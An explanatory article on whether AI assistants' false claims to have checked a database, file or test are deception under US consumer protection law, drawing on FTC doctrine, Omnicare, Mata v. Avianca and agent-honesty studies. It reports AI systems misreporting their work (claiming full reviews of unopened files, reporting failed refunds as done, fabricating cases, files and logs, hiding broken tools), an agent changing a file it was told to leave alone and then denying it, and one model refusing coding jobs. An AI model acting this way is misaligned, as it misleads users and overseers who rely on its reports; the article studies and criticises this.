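# False claims of checking by AI assistants and consumer protection law

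## Deception law and how an AI assistant produces an answer

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Many banks, shops and software firms offer their own assistants that run on the same models. An assistant's answers often include a verification claim, which is a statement or signal that it carried out a check, such as opening a file, searching a database, running a test or comparing two documents. Sometimes the assistant did not carry out the check. For example, a parent asks whether a child's car seat is under recall, and the assistant answers "I checked the recall database today and it is clear" without having queried the database.

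The main US law against misleading customers is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, enforces it. Whether an AI assistant's false claim to have checked something breaks that law depends partly on legal doctrine and partly on how the software works.

### The three elements of deception

Section 5, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" but does not define "deceptive". The working definition comes from the Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to Congress in which the FTC (1983) drew together its earlier cases. Two commissioners dissented, but federal appeals courts now state the law in nearly the same words. Deception has three elements: there is a representation, omission or practice; it is likely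 to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances; and it is material.

A representation can be an express claim, which the seller states in words, or an implied claim, which the audience infers from wording, form or context. An express claim's meaning is clear from its words. The FTC can often determine an implied claim's meaning from the representation itself, and otherwise asks for evidence such as surveys. An omission can be deceptive when the missing information leaves consumers with a misleading belief, though sellers may leave out plenty of useful information without deceiving anyone. By 1983, the FTC had already found it deceptive to fail to perform promised services, which is fairly similar to an AI assistant reporting a check it never made.

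The Commission generally does not act against an honest opinion if consumers understand its source and limitations, but it can act if the speaker misrepresents the basis of the opinion. For example, "I think this seat is fine" is an opinion, but adding "having read the recall notices" makes a factual claim about the basis of that opinion.

The FTC judges a claim by how a reasonable consumer, an ordinary member of the audience, would understand it. It doesn't have to show that the claim actually fooled anyone. It also doesn't protect every misreading, and the 1983 statement repeats an older decision's example of the few people who believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But the FTC wrote that misleading "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is enough, and if a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. When a company targets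 a particular group, such as children or seriously ill people, the FTC judges the claim by how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. It might therefore treat the same sentence differently in an assistant for lawyers and one for schoolchildren.

A claim is material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product or service. Conduct includes what people do after buying a product. The FTC's example is its complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter. This example is relevant to AI assistants because most people who read an assistant's answer are already customers. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it treats claims as material when they significantly involve health or safety. It is more cautious about presuming that implied claims are material.

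Corpay sold fuel cards to businesses and advertised some of them as "Fuel Only". It called the phrase a "misnomer" in its own training slides, because it could restrict the cards to fuel stations but not to fuel. Corpay's expert put non-fuel purchases at 3% of all transactions on those cards. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Corpay, Inc*, Judge Rosenbaum (2026), writing for the Eleventh Circuit, still upheld a judgment against the company on that claim, entered without a trial. So a claim that is true of the great majority of transactions can be deceptive, and a company whose assistant usually makes the checks it reports probably can't defend itself by showing that most of the reports are true.

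Rosenbaum repeats the rule that a practice may be deceptive without proof of intent to deceive, so a court need not decide whether a language model can lie. Knowledge does matter for personal liability. The same court sent the "Fuel Only" count against Corpay's chief executive back to the trial court because the FTC had not established that he had "some knowledge" of the conduct.

The FTC can also choose which cases to bring. It examines a case more closely before acting when the product is cheap, bought often and easy for buyers to judge, because a seller who wants repeat business has little to gain from lying about such a product. An AI assistant may be cheap and used daily, but its users can't easily judge whether a lookup happened, so I don't expect this policy to protect many verification claims.

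### Unfairness

Section 5 also prohibits unfair practices, even if they involve no false statement. Under a separate statutory test, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

This route is harder for false verification claims. If the car seat has no recall, the parent has suffered no obvious injury, even though the assistant falsely claimed to have checked. If the seat does have a recall, the injury may be serious, but the company will reply that the parent could have searched the public database and that the assistant is useful to millions of people. The false claim itself weakens the first argument, because it discourages people from checking for themselves. But proving that effect nearly proves deception, which doesn't require weighing harm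 against benefits.

### Who enforces the law

The FTC can file an administrative complaint or go straight to a federal court for an injunction (FTC, 2025). An administrative law judge hears the complaint, and the commissioners decide any appeal. If the agency's lawyers win, the result is a cease-and-desist order.

The FTC cannot quickly obtain money through either route. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Section 13(b), the provision behind the court route, does not authorise equitable monetary relief. After an administrative order, the FTC can sue for consumer redress, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Civil penalties mostly apply to violations of an existing order or rule. A company's first false verification claim would therefore more likely lead to a federal order governing its future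 conduct than to a fine.

The administrative route has also become less secure. In *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Jones (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit that deceptive advertising claims are so close to the old common-law actions for fraud and deceit that a court, not the agency's own judge, must decide them. The Fifth Circuit vacated the FTC's order over "free" TurboTax advertisements. *Fifth Circuit Holds That the FTC Cannot Use Administrative Adjudication* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, describes the holding as narrow because it covers only deceptive advertising and binds only within that circuit. The Department of Justice also called it narrow when it decided not to ask the Supreme Court for review.

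It is unclear how much the ruling helps AI companies. Section 5 lets a company challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so a company with customers in Texas could choose the Fifth Circuit. But an answer to an existing user's question isn't obviously advertising, so the ruling may not cover it.

State law fills some of the gaps. Consumers cannot sue under Section 5 itself, but Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, found similar statutes in all fifty states, and nearly all of these laws let consumers sue. State attorneys general can typically seek injunctions, civil penalties and restitution. Many states also allow successful consumers to recover lawyers' fees or multiple damages, which makes small claims worth bringing. But coverage is uneven. Gillis and colleagues report that twenty-one states exempt insurance companies and that Mississippi has nearly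 eliminated private suits.

Section 5 has no exception for AI. *FTC Evaluating Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims* (DiResta, 2025) quotes the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, as wanting to enforce existing law when conduct involves AI "no differently than when it does not". On 1 July 2026, the agency proposed a policy statement on "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems (the FTC draft accuracy statement). According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC's earlier work on AI had largely concerned companies' claims about what their products could do.

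Other legal systems have similar tests. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading practices and judges them by an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect" (quoted in Dickinson, 2025, *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*). Overall presentation can mislead even if each fact is correct. The practice must also be likely to lead the consumer to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made, a requirement roughly equivalent to materiality. The UK has kept much the same test, now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, and its Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies without going to court. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law is broader. It prohibits conduct in trade or commerce that misleads or deceives, or is likely to, and has no separate materiality element and no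 need to prove intent.

### How an assistant generates "I checked"

At the core of an AI assistant is a language model, a large neural network that takes in a text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Software around the model picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, and so on until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on everything before it:

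p(answer | input) = p(token 1 | input) × p(token 2 | input, token 1) × …

These probabilities come from training. The developer, the company that builds the model, first trains it to predict the next token across a huge body of text, then trains it further on example conversations and on scores for its answers. Careful professionals often write sentences like "I checked the database", and people who write that have usually done it. After training on their text, a model can give the sentence a high probability wherever a careful answer would contain it. In the formula, whether a lookup happened can affect that probability only through text about it in the input.

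Such text enters the input through tool calls. A model on its own cannot open a web page or a file, but it can generate a request in a fixed format that names an outside program and the data to send it. In the car seat case, the model would generate a request to the recall search with the seat's model number. The surrounding software would recognise the request, pause generation and send the query. The database would return some notices, an empty list or an error, and the software would add that result to the text from which the model continues. The software can also record the time, contents and result of each call in the activity log.

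Ordinary software writes a log entry when a tool call runs, but the model generates the sentence "I checked" token by token, just as it would generate a recipe. If a call ran and its result is in the text the model is continuing, the model is likely to write "I checked", and the sentence is true. If no call ran, the model may still be likely to write it, and nothing stops the sentence from reaching the user unless someone has built in a comparison with the log. Some assistants display "thinking" text before an answer, and the model generates that text the same way, including any line about looking at the database.

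In the simplest case, an assistant claims to have checked something but made no tool call. The claim can also be false if the call failed, or if a search returned only a list of titles and the assistant says it read the notices. If the log covers every tool the assistant had and contains no query to the recall database, the assistant did not query it. A log entry for a successful search, however, does not prove that the answer relied on the results. Re-reading a message requires no tool, so the lack of a log entry is not evidence for or against a claim such as "I re-read your message."

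Researchers use the word hallucination for fluent output that presents false information, or information the model's sources don't support, as fact. A familiar example is an invented court case. A false "I checked" is a hallucination about the assistant's own activity, and it can accompany a correct answer. If the car seat has no recall, "it is clear" is true even though "I checked" is false. Deception under Section 5 does not depend on intent, so a company gains little by explaining that the model hallucinated.

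### The argument in six premises

The case against a false verification claim has six premises, and a company needs to defeat only one of them. The assistant's wording heavily affects how hard they are to establish. Suppose the parent receives one of four answers, and the assistant looked nothing up before giving it. Answer A is "I checked the recall database today and it is clear". Answer B is "Having reviewed the notices, it is clear". Answer C is "It is clear", with a link that the assistant never opened. Answer D is only "It is clear".

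1. **The answer conveys that a check took place.** Answer A does this in so many words. With Answer D it is the main point in dispute.
2. **No such check took place.** The activity log is usually the best evidence, and the company usually holds it.
3. **The statement is the company's.** No employee wrote the sentence, and the developer may be a different firm from the deployer, the company that offers the model to users in a product.
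4. **Reasonable users take the answer to mean that a check took place.** A company may reply that everyone knows chatbots make things up, but a significant minority of reasonable users is enough.
5. **The claim is material.** A parent who believes that the assistant has consulted the database has less reason to consult it.
6. **No warning cures it.** Assistants commonly carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Under the FTC's 1983 statement, pro forma disclaimers may not cure an otherwise deceptive message.

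## What counts as a claim of having checked

A company can dispute the first premise by saying that its assistant never claimed to have checked anything. That defence fails for Answer A because of its wording. For the other three answers, its success depends on what wording and form count as a claim of having checked.

A verification claim reports that someone opened, read, searched, tested or compared something. A complete claim would include who checked, what they checked, how much of it they covered and when. Assistants rarely give all four. "I checked the recall database today" gives the checker, the database and the day, but not whether the search covered every notice for the product. Any one of these details can be false while the others are true, and most hard cases arise that way.

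### Four ways to claim a check

Answer A is an express claim. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examined chat logs that contain similar claims. The study screened 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python from 2023 and 2024, and annotated several hundred in detail. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and could not access the web, access files or run code, so any report of having visited a page or run a program was false. When one user asked the chatbot to test its code before submitting it, if it could, the chatbot described the code as "tested against another website to ensure functionality".

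Answer B ("Having reviewed the notices, it is clear") presupposes the check by mentioning the review in a side phrase, while the main clause is about the seat. A parent who replies "No, it isn't" disputes the seat's status but not the review. The chatbot in the same logs also wrote this way. It told one user what audio format a program produced "after reviewing" a file on the code-sharing site GitHub, although it could not open the file.

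Answer C suggests a check without mentioning one, because it puts a link after "It is clear", and in most writing a citation means that the writer consulted the source. A tick beside "recall status" similarly suggests that something tested it. Progress labels such as "Searching" are less straightforward, because ordinary software, rather than the model, may display them. If the software shows the label when a tool call starts, the label is accurate, because a search did begin, though it may have failed. If the label appears during every pause, or if the model generates the word itself, it is not evidence of a search.

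Layout alone can also amount to a claim of having checked. A user in the programming logs listed eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The chatbot wrote a short program, followed by two combinations under the heading "Output". The heading presented them as the program's result, but no program had produced them. Both combinations add up to 389, but one includes a 6 and the other a 14, and neither number was on the user's list.

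Answer D only asserts, "It is clear". Adding "though I haven't looked anything up" to each answer shows how D differs from the others. The addition contradicts Answers A and B, sounds odd after Answer C, and is a useful warning after Answer D. Answers C and D therefore suggest a check at most, and a few more words could remove that suggestion.

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) made similar distinctions for coding agents, which are assistants that edit files and run commands themselves. They confirmed 547 safety failures among problems that users had reported on GitHub. They labelled 86 of them "deception", meaning that the agent stated without support that it had taken an action or investigated an issue. "Fabrication" (53) also required forged evidence, such as a fake terminal log. "False assurance" (50) covered flawed or unverified work that the agent presented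 in a highly authoritative tone. An incident could have several labels, and users report only what they notice, so these numbers don't show how often agents do this. The labels also describe only the agent's output, not its intent. False assurance, which is close to Answer D, doesn't require a false statement about checking.

### Other false statements

An assistant makes a verification claim when it reports a check, but not when it only reports completing a task. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an incident in which a developer told an agent to add new code without changing any existing code. According to the developer's report, the agent changed a configuration file anyway, then stated that it had reversed the change and that a comparison of the two versions showed no differences. Both statements were false, but only the one about the comparison was a verification claim.

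An answer can be wrong without containing a claim of having checked. When a user asked for the Earth's effective temperature, the chatbot in the programming logs calculated about 0.6 kelvin, roughly 254 degrees too cold, but it hadn't claimed to look anything up. Overconfidence is also different from a claim of having checked. "It is definitely clear" may overstate the evidence even after a real search, and one would test for overconfidence by measuring how often such answers are right.

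Marketing claims about capability describe the product in general. "Our assistant searches live recall data" can be true of a product with a working search tool, even if the assistant didn't use the tool when a particular parent asked. Testing that claim requires evidence of how the product works across many conversations, whereas a single activity log may be enough to show whether "I checked" is true.

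The hardest line to draw is between a verification claim and an inaccurate account of the model's own reasoning. One user asked a chatbot how many parameters a neural network had. It answered 7,155,072, but the counting program it supplied gave 6,565,536 when the user ran it. Asked about the difference, the chatbot replied that "Manual calculations are prone to human error", although no human had done the calculation. That reply concerns how the model reached a number, which happens inside the network and leaves no entry in an activity log. A database query happens outside the model, so someone can confirm or refute a claim to have run one. "I compared the two lists you pasted" falls in between, because it reports a check that needs no tool call.

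If the assistant tells the parent, "I checked the recall database and it is clear", there are four possibilities:

| | The assistant queried the database | The assistant queried nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The seat has no recall | Both statements are true | "It is clear" is true, but "I checked" is false |
| The seat has a recall | "I checked" is true, but "it is clear" is false | Both statements are false |

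A test that scores only the final answer would give full marks to a correct answer accompanied by a false "I checked". Assistants can often be right without checking. O'Brien and colleagues describe a user who pointed a chatbot to a well-known dataset about passengers on the Titanic. The chatbot couldn't open it but used the correct column names, presumably because its training text often described the dataset. For a more obscure weather dataset, it guessed the wrong names. When the resulting program crashed, it told the user to make sure that the columns existed. The user with the Titanic data could have confirmed every column name and still not known whether the chatbot had opened the file.

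### What a bare answer implies

The philosopher Paul Grice gave a reason to think that Answer D implies something about its basis. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), he argued that people interpret one another on the assumption that speakers are cooperating, and he set out maxims that cooperative speakers follow. The maxim of quality is to make your contribution true, and it has two parts: don't say what you believe to be false, and "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." A listener who assumes that the speaker is following this maxim will take "It is clear" to mean that the speaker has adequate evidence.

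Timothy Williamson, another philosopher, defended a stricter rule, the knowledge norm of assertion, under which you should assert something only if you know it. One argument for it uses a lottery. Suppose you tell a friend that her ticket didn't win, based only on the million-to-one odds against it. You were almost certainly right, but she can fairly complain when she learns that you hadn't seen the draw. Answer D may be similar. If most car seats have no recall, "It is clear" is probably true of any given seat, but the parent wanted to know about this one. Some philosophers think assertion requires only reasonable belief, which very good odds might sometimes justify.

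Neither rule is enough to show that "It is clear" implies "I looked it up". The speaker's memory could be adequate evidence, and nobody who hears that Paris is the capital of France assumes that the speaker consulted an atlas. The inference also requires that only a recent look at the record could give adequate evidence on this question. That is plausible for recalls, because a manufacturer can announce one at any time. So Answer D implies some basis, but it implies a lookup only if the reader knows that the subject requires one.

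The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar argument about securities law in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare provided pharmacy services to nursing home residents. Before selling shares, it filed a legally required disclosure document, called a registration statement, which said the company believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes a company liable, whatever its intent, for untrue statements of material fact and for omitting material facts needed to keep its statements from being misleading.

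Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can contain a statement of fact. Her example is a chief executive who says she believes her company's televisions have the highest resolution "because we use a patented technology" that competitors lack. If the company uses no such technology, the statement can create liability even if she sincerely holds the opinion. The FTC takes a similar view of sellers who misrepresent the basis of an opinion.

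Kagan also wrote that an opinion can mislead by omission, because a reasonable investor may take it to convey facts about how the speaker formed it. If a company writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer, investors may have cause to complain, because they probably expected the company to have made "some meaningful legal inquiry" first. The amount of detail matters too. A chief executive's stated belief that there are 1.3 million televisions in the warehouse suggests a more detailed investigation than a stated belief that there are enough to meet demand. By the same reasoning, "none of the 14 notices covers this model" would suggest a search more strongly than "it is clear".

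The argument for an implied basis is in one respect stronger for Answer D than for the statements in Omnicare, because Answer D doesn't even include the words "I believe". The U.S. Supreme Court also drew on the older law of misrepresentation, under which a statement is more likely to imply a basis when the speaker has special knowledge that the listener lacks. The recall database is public, so the assistant has no special knowledge of recalls. But the company can usually find out whether the assistant checked the database, and the parent often can't.

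The Court set several limits, some of which help AI companies. The most important is that context affects how a statement is understood. Investors expect more care in a formal legal filing than in the offhand judgments of daily life, which a chat more closely resembles. Readers also take account of nearby hedges and disclaimers, and of industry customs. An opinion isn't misleading merely because the speaker left out a contrary fact, such as one junior lawyer's doubts about a practice that six senior colleagues had approved. And an investor can't simply complain that the company didn't reveal the basis for its opinion, but must identify particular facts about the inquiry the company did or didn't make. A complete activity log with no search in it would provide such a fact against Answer D.

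I don't think a footnote in the opinion protects a company whose assistant was right without checking, though a company might also argue that it does. According to the footnote, if the chief executive had disbelieved her own statement about the televisions and it had turned out to be true, Section 11 would impose no liability, because an accidentally correct statement is unlikely to harm anyone. The footnote concerns what the speaker believed, whereas "I checked" describes an event. The parent may rely on that claim when deciding whether to search the database, and that kind of effect on conduct matters under Section 5.

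*Omnicare* interprets a securities statute, so it doesn't settle how to treat implied claims under Section 5, which has its own test for them. It is useful here because it describes how reasonable people understand statements of opinion.

The argument so far depends on treating the assistant as a speaker, and a company may object that readers don't see it as one. Grice was describing cooperation between people, and Williamson's rule applies to people who can know things. Someone who understands that a language model generates likely text has no reason to assume that every sentence has been checked, just as nobody assumes that a phone has researched the next word it suggests.

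The objection has some force against Answer D, but people also draw conclusions from machines that they don't regard as speakers. A number on a bathroom scale implies that the scale weighed something. So what Answer D implies depends partly on what kind of machine the reader thinks the assistant is. It may imply very little to a reader who thinks the assistant is a text generator, but it implies a search to one who thinks it is a search tool, a view that has become more reasonable as assistants have gained search tools. The objection hardly affects Answers A and B, because they explicitly report a check, whoever or whatever wrote them.

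### Mata v. Avianca

Steven Schwartz, a lawyer in New York, mistook ChatGPT, a text generator, for a search tool. His client, Roberto Mata, had sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart struck his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that the claim was too late, and Schwartz used ChatGPT to look for cases to the contrary. In a declaration that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, he wrote that he had understood it to be like "a highly sophisticated search engine".

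Judge Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, found that when Schwartz asked for cases, "the chatbot complied by making them up." One invented decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number, a panel of three named judges and citations to other cases, several of which didn't exist either. Schwartz said that details such as case captions and judges' names had made the decisions seem reliable. These details were claims by form, like the link in Answer C.

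Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. According to the transcript in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT first replied that the case was real, a bare assertion like Answer D. When he asked for its source, it apologised for the confusion and explicitly reported a check, writing "Upon double-checking, I found" that the case existed and was available on legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis.

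Judge Castel's order mentions no activity log, but other evidence shows that the report was false. The clerk of the court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the decision wasn't authentic. Castel had already noted that neither Westlaw nor Lexis had the case, so a search of either database could not have found it.

ChatGPT's sentence doesn't specify where it double-checked, but The New Republic reported that it had answered after "double-checking" Westlaw and LexisNexis. The journalist seems to have assumed that ChatGPT had looked in the databases where the case could supposedly be found. One article proves little about readers in general, but it shows how easily a reader can supply the missing part of a verification claim.

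The case is weaker evidence that the false assurance caused the filing. Schwartz's first affidavit suggested that ChatGPT had misled him before he submitted the cases. His later declaration said that he asked ChatGPT about the cases only after the court had ordered his colleague to explain them, when he already suspected the answer. Castel treated the shifting accounts as evidence of bad faith and ordered Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty. The order concerns the lawyers' duties, so it doesn't decide whether OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, deceived anyone.

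The lawyers also made false verification claims. Schwartz swore that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his legal research. Judge Castel found this misleading because it implied that Schwartz had done other, meaningful research, when ChatGPT was the only source of his substantive arguments. Castel treated this implied claim, which resembles the one in Answer B, as seriously as an express statement.

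LoDuca had signed the filing without reading any of the cases in it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a paper to a court certifies that its legal contentions follow "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Even a bare legal assertion in a brief therefore counts as a claim of having checked. Rule 11 doesn't cover an assistant's answer to a parent, so any claim of having checked has to come from the answer and its context.

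### Partial, stale and relayed checks

In the examples so far, the assistant either made the check or did not. Often, though, it makes a check that is narrower, older or more indirect than its answer suggests.

Suppose a tenant uploads a forty-page lease, and the file reader returns only the first ten pages. The assistant replies, "I've read your lease, and there is no fee for leaving early." The log shows that it opened the file, but the claim is still misleading, because confirming that there is no fee requires reading every page. If the assistant had said that the rent was $1,400 and cited page two, the missing pages would matter less. A partial read is most serious when the assistant reports that something isn't there, as with "no recall." An honest answer would make clear how much the assistant had read, for example, "The first ten pages mention no fee."

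A check can be too old to support the claim. Answer A includes the word "today", so it is false if the result is from last week. "I checked and it is clear" gives no date, but the present tense suggests that the result is still current. The acceptable age of a result depends on how fast the facts change and on what the user will do with the answer. Al Hasan and Biswas cite an agent that relied on eight-day-old documentation and tried to overwrite a working system with redundant code. Eight days would make no difference to a question about the text of a repealed law.

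The date of a search can change its result, as with *Varghese*. Judge Castel attached the fake decision as an exhibit to his order in late June 2023. According to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, Westlaw and Lexis then both initially added its full text. A search that would have found nothing in May could have returned *Varghese* soon after the order. An assistant that ran the later search could have truthfully reported finding the text, but would have been wrong to conclude that the case was real.

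A relayed check happens when one model hands part of a task to another. For example, the second model replies "no recalls found", and the first tells the parent, "I checked the database." If the second model did query the database, the parent got the check described in the answer, and few parents would care which program ran it. The statement is false if the second model queried nothing, even though the first model's log shows a completed request and a reassuring reply. An investigator would therefore need the second model's log too.

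Who did the checking matters more when an assistant presents the check as independent. "I had a second model verify this" suggests that the second model examined the evidence itself. That suggestion is false if the second model was given only the first model's conclusion and agreed with it.

Who did the check can also matter when someone takes personal responsibility for it. LoDuca swore in an affidavit that he had been "unable to locate" one of the cases, but he later testified that he had only asked Schwartz to find them. Schwartz had in fact failed to find that case, so the result was accurate. Castel still held that LoDuca had violated Rule 11 by swearing to the affidavit without a basis. An assistant doesn't swear an oath, and a parent who reads "I checked" probably cares more about whether the search happened than about which model ran it.

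## How often AI assistants claim checks they did not make

Statistics can show whether false claims of checking are rare accidents or a regular feature of AI assistants, but they cannot settle whether an assistant made the check it reported in a particular conversation. In one 2026 test, leading models falsely claimed in about a third of their reviews to have read every file. But that test used long, tedious jobs, and there seems to be no comparable figure for ordinary consumer chats.

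### A test using file reviews

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents five jobs that each involved reviewing a folder of 100 to 519 files. The jobs included auditing the security of a billing service, checking 240 mathematical proofs, and turning a software team's backlog into a work plan. The agents had working tools and access to every file. Each folder was also small enough for each commercial model to take in at once, so an agent could have read everything.

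The researchers tested eight commercial models in their makers' own coding products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They also tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download, in Claude Code. Most models did each job twenty times.

To establish what an agent had read, the researchers listed the lines in each file that appeared in no other file. They counted a file as opened if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of the agent's tools. Seeing only the file's name did not count. This method requires no guess about intent, and it is generous to the agent because one line is enough.

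Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each incomplete review with the list of unopened files. It labelled the review an overclaim if the agent claimed to have fully read files it never opened, an omission if the agent didn't mention the gap, and an admission if it did. The researchers had Opus label each incomplete review eight times, and all eight labels matched for 91% of the reviews.

The agents opened every file in only 32% of the 1,140 reviews. The first four columns of figures below are shares of all reviews. The last column is the share of incomplete reviews that the researchers call misleading, meaning they were either overclaims or omissions.

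| Model | Opened every file | Disclosed the gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review | Misleading, among incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96% |
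| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85% |
| Four open-weight models | 39% | 15% | 8% | 38% | 75% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% | 80% |

Gemini's figures come from only 40 reviews, because it refused the three jobs that involved code.

Some of the false claims were specific. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 files in a payments service and reported reading all 221, "not a sample". These are express claims, like Answer A, and the record of tool calls contradicts them.

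The omissions are harder to classify. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. That was true, but compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents, and the agent had never opened 85 of the modules. Whether the sentence is deceptive depends on what a reader would infer from it. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "cross-checked the 240 lemma files" against some meeting minutes, although it had opened only 21 of the files. The researchers counted this as an omission because Gemini didn't claim to have read the files in full. But "cross-checked" is a verification claim, so the 36% figure probably understates how often the agents expressly claimed checks they hadn't made.

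The generous definition of an opened file also lowers the measured rate of overclaiming. Among the reviews that counted as complete, 18% covered less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of their lines, and the test didn't count that as an overclaim.

On the other hand, the prompts asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. Without such a request, an assistant might make fewer statements about its coverage, true or false.

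The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each folder, such as a fraud alarm that someone had switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, while agents that opened every file missed 32%. Unread files explain most of that difference. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines and 2% of the time when they hadn't. Agents that disclosed a gap missed 77% of the defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

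In one review, Claude Opus 5 honestly reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it called the largest unread group "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

### What raises and lowers the rate

Within both the Claude and GPT families, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on how often an incomplete review was misleading. More capable models did tend to open more files, so they had fewer gaps to misreport.

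The researchers also tested whether agents do better when they hand parts of the job to subagents, which are copies of a model working under the first one's direction. They ran six models through 600 reviews with subagents required and 600 with subagents prohibited. With subagents, the average share of files opened rose from 87% to 97%, and false claims of a full review fell from 35% to 16% of all reviews.

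By the researchers' counts, misleading reviews fell from 46% to 31% of all reviews because far fewer reviews were incomplete. Among those that were still incomplete, however, the misleading share rose from 81% to 94%. The share of all reviews better reflects what a customer would experience, but a customer who received an incomplete review was less likely than before to be told it was incomplete.

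The type of job also mattered a great deal. The researchers chose large folders with evidence spread across many files, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between companies. A single query to a recall database is much easier than reading 240 proofs, so the one-third rate of false claims may not apply to it.

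### Failed tasks and broken tools

The agents in OverclaimBench, a test by Smyth and colleagues, could have done the work. Other researchers have studied what agents report when a task has failed or is impossible.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. After each conversation, software compared the company's database with what it should have contained. For instance, an AI agent might tell a customer that it had processed a $686 refund when the database had no record of one.

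Eight models produced 9,876 conversations, of which 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failures (36%), the agent's last message reported success. These false reports occurred in 6% of all conversations. The share of failures in which the agent reported success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani identified the false reports by searching for phrases such as "successfully", and people who read a sample of 200 agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time.

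Most of these statements claim that a task was complete, not that a check took place, so they are only indirect evidence about verification claims. False reports made up 45% of failures for the airline and 47% for the retailer, but only 3% for the telecoms company, where the simulated customer could also see and change the state of the device. Advani suggests that independent checking may discourage false reports, but one industry with 15 such cases isn't enough to establish that. If the suggestion is right, false reports are more likely for users like the parent asking about a car seat, who usually can't see whether a lookup happened.

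Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, made tasks impossible on purpose. They wrote 200 tasks with broken tools, missing documents or irrelevant files, and gave them to 11 models from 2025 or earlier. They define the failure they were looking for as

Φ(report, goal) > Φ(record, goal)

where Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In other words, the final report looks like a success, but the record of what the agent did shows a failure.

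In one set of tasks, the user asked about an attached file after the researchers had disabled every tool that could read it. GPT-4.1 did best, but 27.5% of its answers neither reported the problem nor disclosed another source. For Kimi K2, the figure was 97.5%. In another set, the researchers left a readable file with a similar name in the same folder, and 90% of the time GLM-4.5 answered from the wrong file without disclosing the switch. When agents couldn't download a document, some wrote a fake version, saved it under the requested name and answered questions about it.

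These percentages include many answers with no express claim about the file. If a user asks what an attached contract requires and the assistant simply answers, the answer implies, in the context of the request, that the assistant read the contract. Guo and colleagues also found that strict answer formats, such as multiple choice, made concealment more frequent. An assistant that may reply only with a letter cannot report a broken tool, and a company that designs its product that way is partly responsible for the concealment.

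### Real results from the wrong source

An assistant can also do real work and then misreport which work produced its answer. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined papers written by AI research agents, which run experiments and write up the results. In the benchmark that supplied the papers, only 21 of 135 had passed an integrity check.

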